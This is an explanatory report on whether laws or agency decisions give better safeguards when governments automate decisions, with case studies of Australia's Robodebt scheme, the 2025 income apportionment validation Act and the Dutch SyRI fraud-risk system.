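# Legislation or administrative decision: which gives better safeguards when the state automates decisions?

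## Two ways to authorise an automated system, and three safeguards to compare

Governments use computer systems to decide, or help officials decide, who receives a benefit, how much tax a person owes and whose file an inspector should open. Most federal automation in Australia applies fixed rules, such as a formula in an Act that sets a rate of payment, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). Other systems use statistics. A risk score, for example, estimates how likely a person's file is to contain fraud or error, and an agency uses it to choose whom to investigate. A decision is automated when the computer makes it, or determines so much of the result that the official adds little.

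An automated system can enter government by two routes. In legislative authorisation, a legislature passes a law that permits or requires a particular system or kind of system. In administrative adoption, a ministry or agency introduces the system by its own decision, order or policy, without a new law. Supporters of legislative authorisation expect it to protect people better because elected members debate the system in public before it starts, but whether it does depends a good deal on what the law contains.

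### A scale of legal instruments

The two routes shade into each other, and five instruments mark the steps between them.

| Instrument | Who decides | What an outsider can read | What it takes to change the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law that specifies the system | Legislature | Purpose, data and limits | A new vote |
| Law with a bare enabling provision | Legislature on the power, agency on the system | The power only | An agency decision |
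| Delegated legislation | Minister or agency, under a power in a law | The rules in the decree or order | A new decree or order |
| Published ministerial order | Minister, under general powers | The order | A new order |
| Unpublished agency decision | Officials | Nothing | An internal decision |

An enabling provision is a clause in a law that lets a computer take or prepare a decision. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has had one since 2001. Under section 6A, the Secretary (the head of the department) "may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions". The clause does not identify any program, so the department can replace one with another without returning to Parliament. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 Acts with provisions that authorise automated decisions. Some only give the authority, while others add safeguards. The Attorney-General's Department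 cites a 2024 Act on a register of text message senders as an example of a fuller set. That Act requires the chair of the communications regulator to publish the fact that a computer takes decisions and the provisions under which it does so.

Delegated legislation means binding rules that a minister or agency makes under a power granted by a law. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) discusses a Dutch bill that allowed for such rules on data sharing between agencies. The bill named partnerships in fields such as financial fraud and organised crime, and let the government add others by decree, including in social welfare.

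The formal label of an instrument can therefore be a poor guide to the safeguards it provides. A provision that merely permits an agency to automate decisions counts as legislative authorisation, but it leaves the agency almost as free as an internal memo would. The public may also learn far more from a detailed decree than from the Act above it.

### Three safeguards and a test for each

A system has had prior scrutiny if a named body outside the adopting agency examined the system itself and gave a written opinion before its first real use. A parliamentary vote on a clause like section 6A does not meet this test, because members examine a power and never see a program. Advice from the system's future users does not meet it either. In its 2020 ruling on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, the District Court of The Hague gave little weight to an advisory group whose member organisations,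 as Appelman and colleagues report, had their own interest in catching fraud.

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The test here is whether the legal text contains such a date. A duty to review the system or report on it does not count, because the power continues even after a bad report. A deadline that an agency sets for itself does not count either, because the same officials can lift it.

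Error correction covers finding, reversing and compensating for a single wrong decision or a fault that affects many. Most legal systems offer an appeal against a single wrong decision, but a fault that affects thousands of files is harder to correct because many of the people affected never complain. The Attorney-General's Department distinguishes safeguards that bind an agency without anyone asking from review rights that a person must invoke. It accepts that Robodebt, the scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts, did considerable harm before complaints and court cases could stop it. Human override, an official's power to replace the system's result in an individual case, is also limited because it helps only the person whose file the official opens. The test for error correction is how long it took, after the first wrong decisions, to correct the error for everyone affected, including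 those who never complained.

### When a system needs a law

An official may act only within the powers that the law gives, whether a person or a computer does the work. The Attorney-General's Department sees no need for legislative authority to automate general office functions, such as allocating letters to staff. An agency does need that authority when an Act gives the power to decide and the agency wants a computer to exercise it. Some cases fall in between, such as when a computer recommends an outcome and an official signs it without any significant analysis. Australian courts generally treat only a final or determinative act as a "decision", so the rules may not cover the recommendation. The department concedes, however, that some automated steps influence the result so heavily that they may deserve the same safeguards.

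European states face two further rules. The first, Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, protects private life. Under Article 8(2), a public authority may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several aims, among them the country's economic wellbeing. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights required the interference to have some basis in domestic law, rather than just in practice, and required that people be able to find that law and foresee its effects.

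That rules out a secret agency decision with no legal basis, but it does not require an Act of parliament. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) cites cases in which judges applied the same requirements to instructions from a Bulgarian chief prosecutor and from the Turkish justice ministry. An Act is not always enough either, because the law must also define the limits of officials' discretion and provide adequate safeguards against arbitrary use. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a case about facial recognition, the Court strongly doubted that the Russian provisions met this standard. They allowed officials to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could cover any type of court proceedings. An enabling provision of a dozen words would be open to the same objection. If a measure fails this test, the judges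 can find a violation without asking whether the measure was necessary.

The second rule comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract or the person explicitly consents. Neither suits a tax office or a benefits agency very well, which leaves Article 22(2)(b). It allows EU or national law to authorise the decision if that law also lays down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for such a law. Here too, "law" covers more than statutes. Under recital 41, a legal basis need not be an act of parliament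 unless the national constitution requires one, so a decree may be enough in some countries but not others.

The scope of Article 22 depends on what counts as a decision. The leading ruling on this question is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her, and she asked SCHUFA for her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

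Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary website, explained that two of the three conditions in Article 22 were hardly in dispute, because a refusal of credit is the type of decision the article covers and a computer produces the scores. Whether a score is itself a decision was much less clear. The Court held that it is when the recipient draws strongly on it, and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, SCHUFA could have argued that its score only helped to prepare the decision. The bank would then have made the decision without knowing how the score was produced, and the applicant could not have got an explanation from either of them.

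For governments the ruling matters in two ways. It confirms that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so an authority that wants to take such decisions must fit one of the exceptions. It also fills in what an authorising law has to contain:

- appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures;
- measures to minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies;
- secure handling of the data and protection against discrimination;
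- at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision.

The law must also comply with the GDPR's general rules on processing. A bare enabling provision has none of this content. Even a detailed law can omit a relevant step. The Wiesbaden court doubted the German provision on scoring because it regulated the use of a score but not its calculation.

In SCHUFA, a credit score almost entirely determined whether a person got a loan. When a tax or benefits agency uses a risk score to send files to an inspector, the score determines only who is inspected. Lawyers can still argue over whether the inspector's choice draws strongly on the score, and whether an inspection affects a person as significantly as a refused loan.

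Article 22 may change because the European Commission has proposed to simplify the GDPR. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the fact that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the Commission's structural change to the article. The Council of the EU's April presidency note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a second compromise that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October. The European Parliament aims to settle its position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Talks between the Council and Parliament begin only after that, so the existing article still applies.

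### The arguments for each route

The first argument for legislation is that it allows public debate. Critics can challenge the text of a bill before a known date, and members of parliament can ask a minister in public why a system needs a certain kind of data. How useful this debate is depends on how detailed the bill is. Appelman and colleagues object to the Dutch framework bill because it leaves most particulars to decrees, which rules out an extensive debate on any one system. In 2019, the Dutch Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended separate laws for each sector.

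A more obvious benefit of legislation is that it is published. The Attorney-General's Department could count the 46 Acts in a desk review because their provisions are public, but a desk review cannot find a system that an agency adopted without publishing anything. Legislation may also allow constitutional review, though how much this helps varies by country. In France, the Conseil constitutionnel can strike out a provision before it takes effect. The Dutch constitution forbids courts to test Acts against it, so Dutch challengers rely on treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights. Finally, only a legislature can set an end date that the agency cannot remove.

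However, legislators vote on words, and many faults arise when someone turns those words into code. The Attorney-General's Department's list of errors includes typing mistakes, flawed logic and the rigid use of fixed criteria where the law calls for judgement. The last of these can happen without a computer, as a Maltese case in the Strasbourg court's guide shows. The law described it as "desirable" that a woman seeking fertility treatment be between 25 and 42, but the authority treated the upper age as a strict limit, and the Court found a violation. If a programmer makes the same mistake, the system repeats it in every case, and nobody could find it by reading the bill.

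Legislation is also slow to amend. Section 6A is more than 25 years old, and the department admits that Australia's provisions, which Parliament passed one at a time, do not fit together well. Party discipline also weakens scrutiny, because in a parliamentary system the majority examining a bill usually supports the government that wrote it.

The most serious objection to legislation is that it can protect a bad system from legal challenge. If an agency has no law behind it, a challenger need only show that it lacked the power to act. Once a statute grants that power, the challenger must attack the statute itself or contest decisions one by one. This protection is weaker in Europe, where the Convention and Article 22 both set conditions that an Act can fail to meet, and may be stronger elsewhere.

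Adopting a system by administrative decision has advantages. An agency can test the system on a few hundred files and withdraw it within days if the results are poor. Its staff know the caseload and the disputes that each rule tends to produce. In 2004 Australia's Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, found that complex and frequently amended legislation makes errors in decisions likely. The system should be easier to correct if the agency controls its own software, because it can update the software as each amendment takes effect, whereas a statute that fixed every threshold would need a new vote.

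All of this depends on the agency wanting to find its own mistakes. In 2004 the same council gave Australian agencies sound principles for automated systems, including compliance with administrative law standards, but the Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that the scheme fell short of that principle. Such guidance is not binding, and officials who have promised savings from a system have a reason to leave it running.

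### Why compare pairs from one country

Arguments of this sort can't settle which consideration matters more in practice, and comparing systems across countries is difficult. If a legislated system in France does better than an administrative one in Australia, the cause may be the courts, the data protection authority or the habits of the civil service. Two systems from the same country share most of that setting, so a difference between them is stronger evidence about the effect of the authorisation route. But they still differ in purpose, date and political context, and a ministry may choose legislation because it expects trouble.

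The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Journalists, courts and commissions of inquiry document the systems that went wrong, and write little about a program that has calculated pensions correctly for twenty years. This bias is probably worse for systems adopted by administrative decision, because a successful one may leave no public record if the decision was unpublished, while a legislated one at least appears in the statute book. The known cases therefore can't show how often each route fails, but they can show whether a given system had a safeguard, who used it and how soon.

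## Robodebt: Australian welfare debts raised without legislation

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to claim back welfare payments. Computers compared tax records with benefit records, and the government demanded money from people who appeared to have earned more than they had reported. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Cabinet committee approved it as a budget measure, and Parliament never passed a law allowing its method, so it is a case of administrative adoption. Two later inquiries obtained the departments' emails and drafts, so outsiders can trace how officials learned that the scheme probably needed a law and how it went ahead without one.

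### How the scheme calculated a debt

Most Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. At the time, recipients reported their earnings fortnight by fortnight, and above a small free area each extra dollar reduced the payment. The tax office's figure covered the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme bridged the gap:

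1. It took the person's employment income for a tax year from tax office data.
2. It divided that income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight of the year.
3. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
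5. If the person failed to show this, the department demanded back the part of the benefit that the averaged income would have ruled out.

In a simplified example of the fault, a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no income, which she reports correctly. Her benefit would fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above a free area of A$100 a fortnight (a 50% taper).

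| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work, no benefit | 13 fortnights on benefit, no work |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging (A$13,000 ÷ 26) | A$500 | A$500 |
| Averaged earnings above the A$100 free area | No benefit to reduce | A$400 |
| Supposed overpayment at 50% | None | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment over 13 fortnights | None | A$2,600 |

She owes nothing, yet the scheme produces a debt of A$2,600. The false debt grows with her wages in the months when she claimed nothing. If she had earned A$2,000 a fortnight in her old job, the average would be A$1,000 and the debt would be A$5,850.

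Cases like hers were common. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the Australian National University, analysed official data for the Royal Commission into Robodebt. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he explains that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, and many people received benefits for only part of a tax year. Students were especially exposed, he writes in Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

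Australian agencies had matched income data and sometimes averaged it since the mid-1990s or earlier. Before Robodebt, experienced officers first asked employers and the recipient for details, and averaged only when they couldn't establish what the person had earned in each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found few signs that this older practice had overestimated people's income, or that many had complained. Robodebt removed most of the investigation. In November 2014 a manager at Human Services told a senior colleague that tax data for 2013–14 had flagged 260,000 people, while her staff could check about 30,000 of the riskiest cases that year. Automation would let the department pursue the rest.

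It could do so because it no longer had to find the evidence itself. In a planning paper from March 2014, people could already either phone the department to discuss the figures or do nothing, in which case the department would apply them. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five or six years earlier. Joel Townsend, who directs the legal clinics at Monash University, told LSJ, a lawyers' magazine, that many disadvantaged people would inevitably fail to meet such a demand.

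### The legal advice and the Cabinet proposal

Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation. Staff at Human Services devised the scheme, and at first they saw no legal obstacle. In a minute of June 2014, Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote that "the legislation itself is not a barrier" and cited a provision that he thought allowed averaging. He saw departmental policy as the obstacle, because it permitted averaging only as a last resort.

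In July a lawyer at Human Services questioned the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". By December, before the department had launched anything, the compliance branch had calculated that averaging increased debts by 13.06% across the 866,857 records it planned to use.

Social Services was much more critical of the method. On 7 November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, advised that it "does not accord with legislation", because the law assesses employment income fortnight by fortnight. He couldn't see how an official could validly determine a debt this way, or how the department could defend one in a tribunal. On 18 December a departmental lawyer formally advised, in a single sentence, that a debt calculated by smoothing income "may not be derived consistently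 with the legislative framework". Nobody passed this advice on to Human Services before Christmas. Six days earlier the compliance branch at Human Services had circulated a draft budget proposal with a checklist that had "no" beside "Is legislation required". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any of the department's lawyers had seen it.

Section 6A already allowed automation, so automation itself was not the legal problem. The programs still had to count income in the fortnight when the person earned, derived or received it.

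Social Services raised the need for legislation with Human Services in January and February 2015. On 12 February Human Services sent a minute to Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, which projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion. *Justice for Robodebt*, a set of lecture slides from James Cook University, reproduces the key warning that, according to Social Services, "legislative change would also be needed to implement this initiative". By signing the minute on 20 February, Morrison agreed that the departments should prepare a package of policy and legislative changes, but the Royal Commission found that he did nothing to make sure they did.

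In the following weeks, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two officials at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging was central to it. He later admitted to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had drafted the changes that gave this impression. Without averaging, the scheme no longer appeared to need legislation. The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015 as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The document given to ministers did not mention averaging or any legal obstacle to it, and the Royal Commission found that these omissions were apt to mislead them.

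In a budget, Parliament votes on the money a government wants to spend, and a measure with a name like "Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments" can pass with only a title and a sum. A bill to permit averaging would have had to state the averaging rule and pass the Senate, where the government had no majority in 2015.

The documents show that both departments and the responsible minister had a written warning about legislation, and that nobody drafted any. The findings do not establish that officials used the budget to avoid Parliament. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that Withnell meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, and thought he might have come to agree with his colleagues by late February that no law was necessary.

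Social Services examined the idea before launch and put its objections in writing, but it was a partner in the scheme, and its minister took the proposal to Cabinet. Its advice stayed inside government, so this was not scrutiny by an outside body. The scheme also had no expiry date in any legal text, and it continued under new program names in 2017 and 2018.

### Four years of warnings

Human Services piloted the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. By the end of that year it was sending more than 20,000 letters a week. Journalists reported on people who had received false debts, and critics questioned whether the method was legal. In December Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, told television viewers, "We will find you, we will track you down". The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to fix problems with how it treated recipients, but it kept averaging income.

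People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2016 and 2017 its members questioned the legal basis of averaging in a series of cases, and on 8 March 2017 one ruled explicitly that the method was unlawful. The department did not appeal, and it kept sending the same letter to other people. It could do so because first-level rulings were unpublished and settled only the individual case. An appeal would have gone to a level of the tribunal that published its decisions. The Royal Commission found that neither department had examined the rulings properly or had a system for doing so.

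The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation in January 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, left the 2014 advice out of the first reply. A second reply included it but led the Ombudsman to believe that the advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since changed its plans. The Ombudsman reported in April. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the report found that the scheme complied with legislation and policy, but the Royal Commission, as LSJ reports, concluded that the report did not deal with legality. Either way, the government could present the report as an independent endorsement, and the scheme resumed.

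Most of the reviews came after these warnings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists, in a footnote, 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two programs that followed. About four in five reviews therefore took place after the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent, in the Royal Commission's view.

A Senate committee held an inquiry in 2017 and recommended suspending the scheme until the government had dealt with its procedural unfairness. A second inquiry began in 2019, and ministers refused to give it their legal advice. Senators could question officials and publish testimony, but they had no power to stop a program the government had set up without legislation. Their final report in 2022 called for a royal commission.

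It took litigation to end the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, brought Federal Court cases for two women. The department cancelled the debt of the first, Madeleine Masterton, before a judge could rule on it. The second, Deanna Amato, had lost her tax refund to a debt based on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging breached social security law. On 27 November, almost five years after Social Services received its legal advice, the government consented to orders declaring Amato's debt invalid, so the court never heard a full defence of the method.

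The government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged tax data alone. In mid-2020 it undertook to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to repay what it had collected. LSJ puts the refunds at more than A$720 million for about 430,000 debts. People received refunds whether or not they had complained, so this was the first step that corrected the error for everyone. By the test set out earlier, correcting the error took five years from the first letters.

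### Compensation and findings on officials

Refunds did not make up for the harm the debts had already caused. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, found in 2017 that A$11,500 had gone from her bank account overnight, although she had agreed to a payment plan. She told Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) that she could not then afford medical care for her sick daughter. The Royal Commission also heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives.

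The firm Gordon Legal brought a class action, and the government settled in November 2020 for A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 called the scheme "a shameful chapter in the administration of the Commonwealth social security system". Ministers repeated the phrase in the Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. About 648,000 people belonged to the class, but some 202,000 were not eligible for a share because officials had calculated their debts from payslips or bank statements those people had sent in.

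The Royal Commission's evidence about what officials had known gave the lawyers grounds to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. That brings compensation to A$587 million, excluding legal and administrative costs. The government had budgeted for savings of more than A$1 billion, but it has repaid most of what it collected.

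A new government established the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She reported on 7 July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Australian Federal Police (2024) summary of her report lists the institutions that failed to hinder the scheme: the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the privacy regulator and the office that coordinates government legal work. All existed before the scheme began, and some had the power to demand information, but none could examine the scheme before launch. The Ombudsman also depended on the departments for the advice that would have exposed it.

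In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy commissioner took over the inquiry. On 11 March 2026 she found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by misleading Social Services in 2015 and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. She cleared the other four. Morrison (2026) welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, saying it cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

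Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted as a result of the inquiry. They made their admissions in private hearings, and the law bars prosecutors from using that evidence. Without it, the deputy commissioner thought there was too little evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including two on government-wide rules and audits for automated decisions. Several others address the stage at which the legal warning disappeared. They would require every new budget proposal to include the legal advice and to state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully, separately from any law needed to authorise the spending. According to the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), the government had changed its Cabinet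 procedures along these lines by November 2024, although it preferred summaries of the advice to full copies. This is a useful safeguard, but it depends on officials describing the proposal honestly, and in 2015 the description had changed before it reached ministers.

### If Parliament had permitted averaging

The government lost because it lacked legal authority for the debts, but a law authorising them would not have made them accurate. Suppose Parliament had passed an amendment in 2015 that let officials treat one twenty-sixth of a person's annual wages as income for each fortnight. The woman in the example would still have earned nothing during her 13 fortnights on benefit, but she would have lawfully owed A$2,600. The tribunal member who ruled against averaging in March 2017 would have had to uphold debts like hers, and Amato would have had no case. A milder law might have let officials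 use averages only when a person sent no payslips. That would have protected people who kept good records and answered their letters, but others would still have received false debts.

A bill to permit averaging could have done more good by being defeated or amended. Officials at Social Services had immediately thought the idea indefensible, and a Senate committee could have heard the same from outside experts. The Royal Commission asked Whiteford to consider whether a law permitting averaging would have fitted the long-standing policy of encouraging recipients to work part-time. In his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), he found averaging completely inconsistent with the policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. Fortnightly assessment lets people take a few months' work without losing support in the months before or after it.

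The bill would also have had to be retrospective. The scheme first targeted a backlog of tax records from 2010–11 to 2012–13, so Parliament would have had to change the rules for payments that people had already received and spent. Opponents would have had an obvious reason to attack the bill, but it is hard to know whether they would have defeated it, since Australia's Parliament has the power to make retrospective laws and governments sometimes win such votes.

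### Income apportionment and the Act of 2025

In 2025 Parliament had to decide what to do about another unlawful way of calculating benefits. Income apportionment spreads the wages from one pay period over two or more benefit fortnights when the dates do not line up. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025) describes a hypothetical casual worker who is entitled to A$526.50 over two fortnights on the earnings she reported, but to only A$463.80 after apportionment. An official reviewing her file would find an overpayment of A$62.70.

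Officials had used the method since at least 1991, and it may have affected debts of A$4.4 billion owed by more than 3 million people. They stopped in December 2020, when a new law required officials to count wages at the time employers paid them. By early 2021, after questions in the Senate and several tribunal decisions, the departments knew about the problem. The public learned of it only in August 2023, when the Ombudsman published a statement.

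Apportionment did less damage per person than Robodebt, because officials started from actual pay periods. Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, sampled 970 debts involving wages and found that 614 of them relied on it. Staff had enough evidence to recalculate 410:

- 264 debts fell, by a median of A$99;
- 119 rose, by a median of A$67;
- 12 stayed the same;
- in 15 cases the government turned out to owe the person money.

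Errors were larger among people who had gone to the tribunal. Among those whose debts were reduced, the median reduction was A$352. The government contacted 159 people whose criminal prosecutions had involved the method, and two people with affected convictions were in custody in November 2023.

The government considered waiving or recalculating all the affected debts, according to the Office of Impact Analysis, which publishes assessments of new policies. The government decided against both, and the minister said recalculation would take billions of dollars from frontline services. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) instead makes the old calculations retrospectively valid, so no decision is invalid merely because an official used apportionment. People with debts from September 2003 to December 2020 can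 apply for a payment. They get back the full amount of a debt under A$200, or between A$200 and A$600 for a larger one. Anyone who accepts gives up the right to sue over the method. According to the official assessment, validation would have minimal practical impact on individuals. It would also allow the government to resume work on about 160,000 paused debts, according to the Office of Impact Analysis (2025).

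The legislative route opened the matter to public scrutiny. Three parliamentary committees reported on the bill, and the Parliamentary Library pointed out that the government's explanatory memorandum did not justify validating the method retrospectively. Anglicare Australia, a charity network, objected that people would lose the chance to have their cases properly considered. The Ombudsman was concerned that the bill did nothing about wrongful prosecutions. Parliament still passed it, and left details of the payment scheme to delegated legislation.

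For most people in the sample, the payment probably exceeds the error. That makes validation easier to defend here than it would have been for Robodebt, and it spares people whose debts would have risen. But someone with a large error can no longer hope for a ruling like Amato's, because validation removed the legal fault that such a case would rely on.

The Act excludes Robodebt from the validation, though not very clearly. Some people who received Robodebt letters sent in payslips, and officials used those to recalculate their debts, probably by apportionment in many cases. The exclusion clause does not mention averaged tax data, and the Parliamentary Library could not tell how the clause would apply to these people's debts.

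## SyRI and the childcare benefit risk model in the Netherlands

During the 2010s the Dutch government ran two systems that scored people for the risk of benefit fraud. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, linked files from several agencies to pick out residents of poor neighbourhoods for investigation. An Act of parliament authorised it from 2014 until a court intervened in 2020. The tax administration introduced the other system, a risk model for childcare benefit applications, by its own decision. Its officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The state is still paying compensation almost six years later.

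### How SyRI chose whom to investigate

The Minister of Social Affairs and Employment operated SyRI for other public bodies, among them municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and the agencies that pay unemployment benefit and state pensions. Two or more of these bodies had to form a partnership for a particular project. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges set out what happened next:

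1. The partners sent the minister a request that stated the project's aim, the data each partner would supply, and the risk model and indicators they wanted to use.
2. A national steering group, with members from the same agencies and from the police and the prosecution service, advised the minister, who announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette.
3. The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data for municipalities, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes and linked the files.
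4. The foundation ran the risk model over the coded records, decoded those that scored high enough and passed them to the labour inspectorate.
5. Analysts at the inspectorate discarded the cases they considered false alarms, and the minister sent the partners a "risk report" on each of the others.
6. The partners had to tell the minister within 20 months what they had done with the reports.

An indicator was a fact that made some kind of fraud plausible. Ministers gave parliament examples such as a bank balance that grows enormously in a year, or a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles within a short time. The State told the court that each indicator carried points, with more points for rarer facts, and that a total above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit. If the garages were worth four points, the vehicles three and the cut-off were six, a person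 would need both to be referred to the analysts. These numbers are invented, because the State never disclosed the real indicators, points or cut-off.

A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and officials could not impose a penalty based on a report alone. But the report could stay in a register for two years without the knowledge of the person it concerned, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

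The labour inspectorate had validated only one risk model, which it designed for use on whole neighbourhoods. The government applied this model only in what it called problem districts, and the five projects it started there under the new law achieved little.

| Project | Start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven | 2015 | Staff worked around faulty data for half of the investigation and did not use SyRI for the rest |
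| Rotterdam, Afrikaander neighbourhood | 2016 | The city cancelled it after a month for lack of capacity |
| Capelle aan den IJssel | 2016 | SyRI found nothing that other methods had missed, and nobody followed up its leads |
| Rotterdam, Bloemhof and Hillesluis | 2018 | The mayor cancelled it in July 2019, after residents had protested |
| Haarlem, Schalkwijk | 2018 | The city cancelled it for lack of time |

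### Ten years of practice before the law

The agencies had worked in a similar way for a decade before SyRI had a legal basis of its own. In 2003 they signed a cooperation agreement against benefit fraud, tax fraud and illegal work. Two years later a project named Waterproof compared water bills with the registered living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities, presumably because a single person who uses enough water for two may have an undeclared partner. The data protection authority criticised how the project linked records. Investigators at the ministry then set up a separate environment for linking files, called the black box, and developed risk profiles in it until 2010. Between 2008 and 2014 the agencies used SyRI or one of its forerunners in 22 of their 160 joint projects.

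Consultants who evaluated the black box for the ministry in 2011 thought general data protection law already allowed it. The government still told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it wanted a separate legal basis to provide transparency and a clear division of tasks. That motive was reasonable, but the bill would write into law a method already in use, so ministers had little reason to redesign it.

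In December 2012 the Council of State heavily criticised the bill. The Tweede Kamer's *Advies Raad van State en nader rapport* (2013) contains its objections and the minister's replies. The Council called the purpose of the data processing broad and vague, and thought citizens could not foresee how the government would use their information. The bill also had no provision for telling them. The Council objected to the phrase "increased risk" as well, because a person with two characteristics that make fraud statistically more likely may still be very unlikely to commit it. If, say, one in a hundred claimants commits fraud, but three in a hundred of those with the characteristics do, their risk is three times as high, yet 97 of every 100 reports would concern innocent people.

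The minister accepted some of this. He deleted a vague reference to "related abuses", added examples of increased risk to the explanatory notes, and dropped the word "anonymous" from the system's name after the Council pointed out that it did not fit. But he kept the purpose broad so that it would cover all the agencies that already worked together. He also kept the power to add new agencies by ministerial order, because a decree might take too long.

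The data protection authority also gave negative advice in 2012. It found that the government had not shown that SyRI was proportionate or that a less intrusive method would be inadequate, and it wanted the government to inform people on the risk list. It repeated its concerns about proportionality when it reviewed a revised text in 2013.

Neither house of parliament took up these warnings. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2013), the lower house passed the bill on 12 September 2013 without a debate or a vote, alongside a bill on financial conglomerates. The Dutch call such an item a *hamerstuk*, because the chair simply brings down the gavel. The responsible committee of the upper house had no remarks, as it stated in the Eerste Kamer's *Eindverslag van de vaste commissie voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2013). The full house approved the bill on 1 October, again without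 debate or vote, as the Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstukken* (2013) records. The provisions took effect in January 2014 as section 65 of the SUWI Act, which governs the agencies that pay benefits. (Dutch lawyers call a section of an Act an article, so it also appears as Article 65.)

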